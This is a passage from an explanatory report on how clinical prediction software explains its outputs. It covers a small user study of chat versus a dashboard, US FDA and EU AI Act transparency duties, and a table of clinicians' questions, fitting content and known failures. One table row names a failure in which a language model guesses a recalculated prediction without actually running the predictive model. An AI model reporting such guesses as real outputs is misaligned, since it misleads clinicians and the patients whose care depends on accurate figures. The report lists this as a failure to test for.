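Chat confused one participant, who had to describe the model that made the predictions but described the language model that was answering the questions. The dashboard kept the predictive model visibly separate. All three interviewed participants recommended a tool that combines chat and a dashboard.

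### What the law requires

Neither US nor EU rules prescribe an explanation technique. For software to stay outside US device regulation, the FDA recommends that developers describe the algorithm, the data and the patient's facts, and tell professionals what the software is for, which patients and users it suits, and what inputs it needs. These recommendations are not binding, and software that does not let professionals review the basis of its advice can still reach the market as a regulated device. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is binding and covers high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Their providers must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the data behind the system. Users must receive the information they need to interpret the output, but providers must describe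 features that help to explain it only "where applicable". The Act set August 2027 as the start date for these duties for medical devices, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it by up to a year. Most of these requirements correspond to the question bank's categories of data, output and performance, so a team could meet many of them with good documentation and still leave a clinician's "why" questions unanswered.

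### Questions, content and failures

The table matches common questions with content that can answer them, and with a failure that a team should test for.

| Question | Content | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the software flag this patient? | Feature importance for this patient | Users take the global ranking for the patient's own, or read associations as causes |
| Why this patient and not that one? | The inputs that differ between the two | The chart compares the patient with the average instead |
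| How can I lower the risk? | Factors that someone can change, with links to proven treatments | The list includes things nobody can change, or changes that lower only the prediction |
| What if this value were different? | The model's recalculated prediction | A language model guesses without running the model |
| Were the training patients like mine? | Who is in the data and who is missing | The summary omits the group that the clinician is asking about |
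| Where does it go wrong? | Error rates for groups of patients | The screen gives only a confidence figure for one prediction |
| What is known about this factor? | A guideline passage with its source | The passage is irrelevant, or users mistake it for the model's reason |
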